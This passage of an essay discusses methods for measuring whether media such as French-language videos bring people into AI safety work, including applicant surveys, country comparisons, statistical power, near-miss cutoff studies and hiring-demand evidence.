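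A similar exercise for AI Safety Camp shows how much depends on the method. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, which the camp commissioned, surveyed its past participants and looked up the careers of 101 of them. (Arb's directors had attended the camp themselves.) Holton and Yagudin got four very different answers:

| Who counts as a new researcher because of the camp | Result |
|---|---|
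| People with no AI publication before the camp and at least one afterwards | 21 of 101 (20.8%) |
| The same, leaving out those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |
| The same, assuming that the camp was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 (1.6%) |

They settled on 5–10%. BlueDot's 20 people are about 6% of those it accepted, which is within that range, but both figures depend on someone's judgement about what a person would otherwise have done.

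### What people name when asked about influences

In its 2023 survey, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list. The most common answers were university groups, named by 82 people (25%), and 80,000 Hours, named by 66 (20%). Thirty-seven (11%) named Yudkowsky's writing and 12 (4%) named LessWrong.

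The common answers in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* include no video channel and nothing identifiably in a language other than English. But the smallest entries had five people, so a channel that four people named might not appear. The 80,000 Hours podcast could account for some of the 66 people who named 80,000 Hours. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before Ego's video and most of The Flares' work on AI. Coefficient Giving also warns that it found some respondents through organisations that recruit people, and that respondents may have had its grantees in mind.

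This is some evidence that non-English channels were not a leading influence on the people an American grantmaker knew about in 2023. It can't show how those channels affect people now, or how they affect people outside that network.

### Comparing countries before and after a video

When a video in one language reaches a large audience, researchers can test its effect by comparing countries. If Ego's video recruited people, applications from French-speaking countries should have risen more than applications from elsewhere after it came out.

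Suppose a programme received 35 applications from French-speaking countries before the video and 60 afterwards, while applications from other countries rose from 105 to 126. That is a 20% rise, and the same rise in French-speaking countries would have taken them from 35 to 42, so 42 is a reasonable guess at what would have happened without the video. The estimated effect of the video is then 60 − 42 = 18 applications. The other seven of the 25 extra applications probably came from the general growth of interest in AI.

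A comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* also used timing to estimate Rob Miles's share of respondents, but it made no comparison with places that the publicity didn't reach.

The comparison works only if applications from French-speaking countries would otherwise have grown like those from other countries. An extra ML4Good camp near Lyon could raise French applications by itself, so ML4Good's figures are hard to use. BlueDot's online courses would be better, because French speakers can join them from anywhere and beginners can take them soon after seeing a video. Researchers could check the method by repeating the calculation for a period without a large French video, when any apparent effect must have another cause.

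A channel that plans to dub a video could run a stronger test by drawing lots for the order of release. With eight languages, it could release four versions first and the other four six months later, then compare the increase in applications from countries that speak the early languages with the increase from countries that speak the later ones. There are 70 ways to choose four languages out of eight, so the early four would have the four largest increases by chance only 1 time in 70 (1.4%). The channel would have to switch off YouTube's automatic dubbing, or speakers of the later languages could watch early.

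### How large a rise would need to be

One bootcamp round is too small to detect most of the effects that a video might have. ML4Good's rounds draw about 140 applications. If people apply independently of one another, the number varies by chance from round to round, with a standard deviation of about its square root. For A applications in one round and B in the next, the usual test is

z = (B − A) / √(A + B).

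A z of at least 1.96 means that a difference this large, in either direction, would occur less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed. With A = 140, z is 1.92 if B = 174 and 35/√315 = 1.97 if B = 175, so the second round needs about 175 applications, 25% more than the first.

If a video raised the expected number to 175, the actual number would still fall below 175 by chance about half the time, and the study would miss the effect. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the video would have to raise the expected number to about 191, an increase of 36%.

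| Applications before | Applications needed afterwards | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 54 | 54% |
| 140 | 175 | 25% |
| 560 | 628 | 12% |
| 1,400 | 1,506 | 8% |

Pooling applications across programmes makes smaller percentage rises detectable, because random variation grows more slowly than the total. Ten times as many applications bring only about three times as much random variation. Together, BlueDot, MATS, ARENA and ML4Good could detect an 8% rise that none of them could detect alone in a round of 140 applications.

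But a French video is unlikely to affect applicants in Brazil, so including them in the pool makes its effect harder to see. If 35 of ML4Good's 140 applicants came from French-speaking countries, 19 extra applications from those countries would be enough to detect an effect, compared with 35 extra across all countries. The best data would therefore be applications from French-speaking countries to several programmes, counting each person only once.

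Allowing for growth elsewhere further raises the number of applications needed to pass the test, because applications from the comparison countries also vary by chance. In the example with 60 applications after the video, the estimated effect of 18 could easily be due to chance. The video would need to be followed by 69 applications to pass.

The formula also assumes that only chance and the video cause differences between rounds. But MATS's applications rose 70% between its ninth and tenth rounds, so a 25% rise would be weak evidence of the video's effect without data from comparison countries and several earlier rounds.

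Timing also affects whether a study could detect an effect. At the illustrative rate of one application per 100,000 views, Ego's video would have produced 40 applications. A study might notice them if they all went to one programme in one round, but not if they arrived over three years.

### Tracked links and questions for every applicant

Labelled links like BlueDot's would identify some of the people who apply straight after watching a video, and the creator could read a short address aloud for people watching on a television. The programme could then follow those applicants into training and work, with their consent. Counting them would give a minimum for how many people applied through the video, though some might have applied without it.

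If programmes asked every applicant where they first learned about AI risk, and in what language, they would reach more of the people who take years to decide. Including rejected applicants would help programmes avoid confusing what brings people into the field with what selectors like. To find out whether media cause people to enter, programmes would also have to ask similar students who never applied.

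Suppose 30 of 100 French applicants had seen a particular video before they became interested in AI risk, compared with 10 of 100 fellow students. The applicants' odds of having seen it would be (30/70) ÷ (10/90) = 3.9 times the other students' odds, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 8.4. This comparison would be much better evidence than the 30% alone.

This result could still be misleading, because curious students may both watch more science videos and apply to more programmes. Researchers could check by asking students whether they had seen another popular video by the same creator, on a subject unrelated to AI. If applicants were also 3.9 times as likely to have seen that video, the result would reflect their viewing habits rather than an effect of the AI video.

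### Following up people who narrowly missed a place

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above a programme's cutoff with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Programmes already score applicants, and small differences in score are weak evidence of differences in talent. In one exercise, a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior ones, and the two strongest performers had at first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If the people just above the cutoff were much more likely to be working full-time on AI safety 18 months later, the programme would probably be the reason. Much of this information is public on LinkedIn, so researchers wouldn't have to rely on a survey.

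MATS made about 120 offers in one recent round and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. With 63 people in each group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 24 percentage points, such as 50% against 26%. To have the same chance of detecting 50% against 35%, it would need about 170 people in each group, so it would have to combine data from several rounds or programmes.

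Applicants who narrowly miss one round sometimes get into a later one. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* notes that the application form asks whether someone has applied before, but not when. Someone who narrowly missed one round and got into the next would belong in both the near-miss and admitted groups, and MATS would have to match names to find them.

Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good replied with a different objection. The camps expect most of their impact to come from perhaps the top three participants, while this method compares the fifteenth-ranked applicant with the sixteenth. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to get into the field on their own. Both could be right, and a near-miss study can't settle the question.

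Such a study tests the effect of training, but it could also help test the effect of media if programmes recorded where applicants first learned about AI risk. Perhaps LessWrong readers who narrowly miss a place usually carry on because they already know people in the field, while people who started with a French video usually give up. The video would then bring in researchers only when a training place was available afterwards, and a donor who wanted more researchers would have to pay for both the video and the place.

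### Memory

Any study that asks people what influenced them relies on their memories, which change over time. Someone who now works in AI safety has a reason to remember a video about it, while a classmate who saw the same video and became an accountant has probably forgotten it. Comparing the two would make the video look more influential than it was. But someone who entered the field and has since read hundreds of LessWrong articles may also forget the video, which would make it look less influential than it was.

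Programmes could measure how often people stop naming media as an influence by asking the same people what brought them to the field when they apply and again two years later. If 40 people named a French video when they applied and only 25 of them named it two years later, surveys of established researchers would miss more than a third of such cases. Checking the first answer is harder because some applicants will have seen the video years before they applied.

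An even better study would survey people before they know how their careers will turn out. A lecturer in Paris could ask 500 first-year computer science students which videos on AI they had seen and what they planned to do, then look up their careers three years later. This would extend BlueDot's method to people who had not yet applied for anything. Very few of the 500 would enter AI safety, though, so it would be better to count students who later took an introductory course.

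### Does the field need more junior people?

Even a video shown to bring in applicants might add little to the field if organisations can't employ them. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, and found many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, so organisations mainly hired people who could work with little supervision. They also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical workers within two to five years, because experienced engineers get more out of AI agents and notice more of their mistakes. MATS had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had predicted demand.

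*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also finds shortages of research managers, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people who combine technical and policy skills. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that the greatest need is outside research, and that the programmes leave too few people for advocacy and running organisations.

Other evidence suggests that good beginners are still scarce. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. The person who rates applicants for ML4Good described the same problem at bootcamps, where organisers might take 15 people when they had room for 25 because too few applicants were good enough. If so, a strong applicant who discovered the field through a French video would fill an empty place rather than take somebody else's.

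Coefficient Giving's AI safety capacity building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one of the team's grantmakers said that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, so recruiting them makes sense even if advanced AI arrives soon. Another commenter guessed that half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Someone replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the situation rather than from research, and the commenter who had made the guess agreed that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications.

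If experienced people are the main shortage, who a channel reaches matters more than how many people it reaches. A podcast that persuaded five French civil servants or engineering managers to change jobs could do more for the field than a video that sent 50 students to a bootcamp. Most training programmes would count the students but miss the civil servants, who might go straight into a government post.

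Employers could help settle the dispute. Thomas-Walters suggests looking at how long vacancies stay open, how often organisations re-advertise them, how many people apply for each job, and why searches fail. Hiring managers could say whom they would have hired if the chosen candidate had never applied. 80,000 Hours has come closest to asking this, reporting 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. If French employers usually had an equally good second choice, more applicants from French videos would mainly increase competition for the same jobs.
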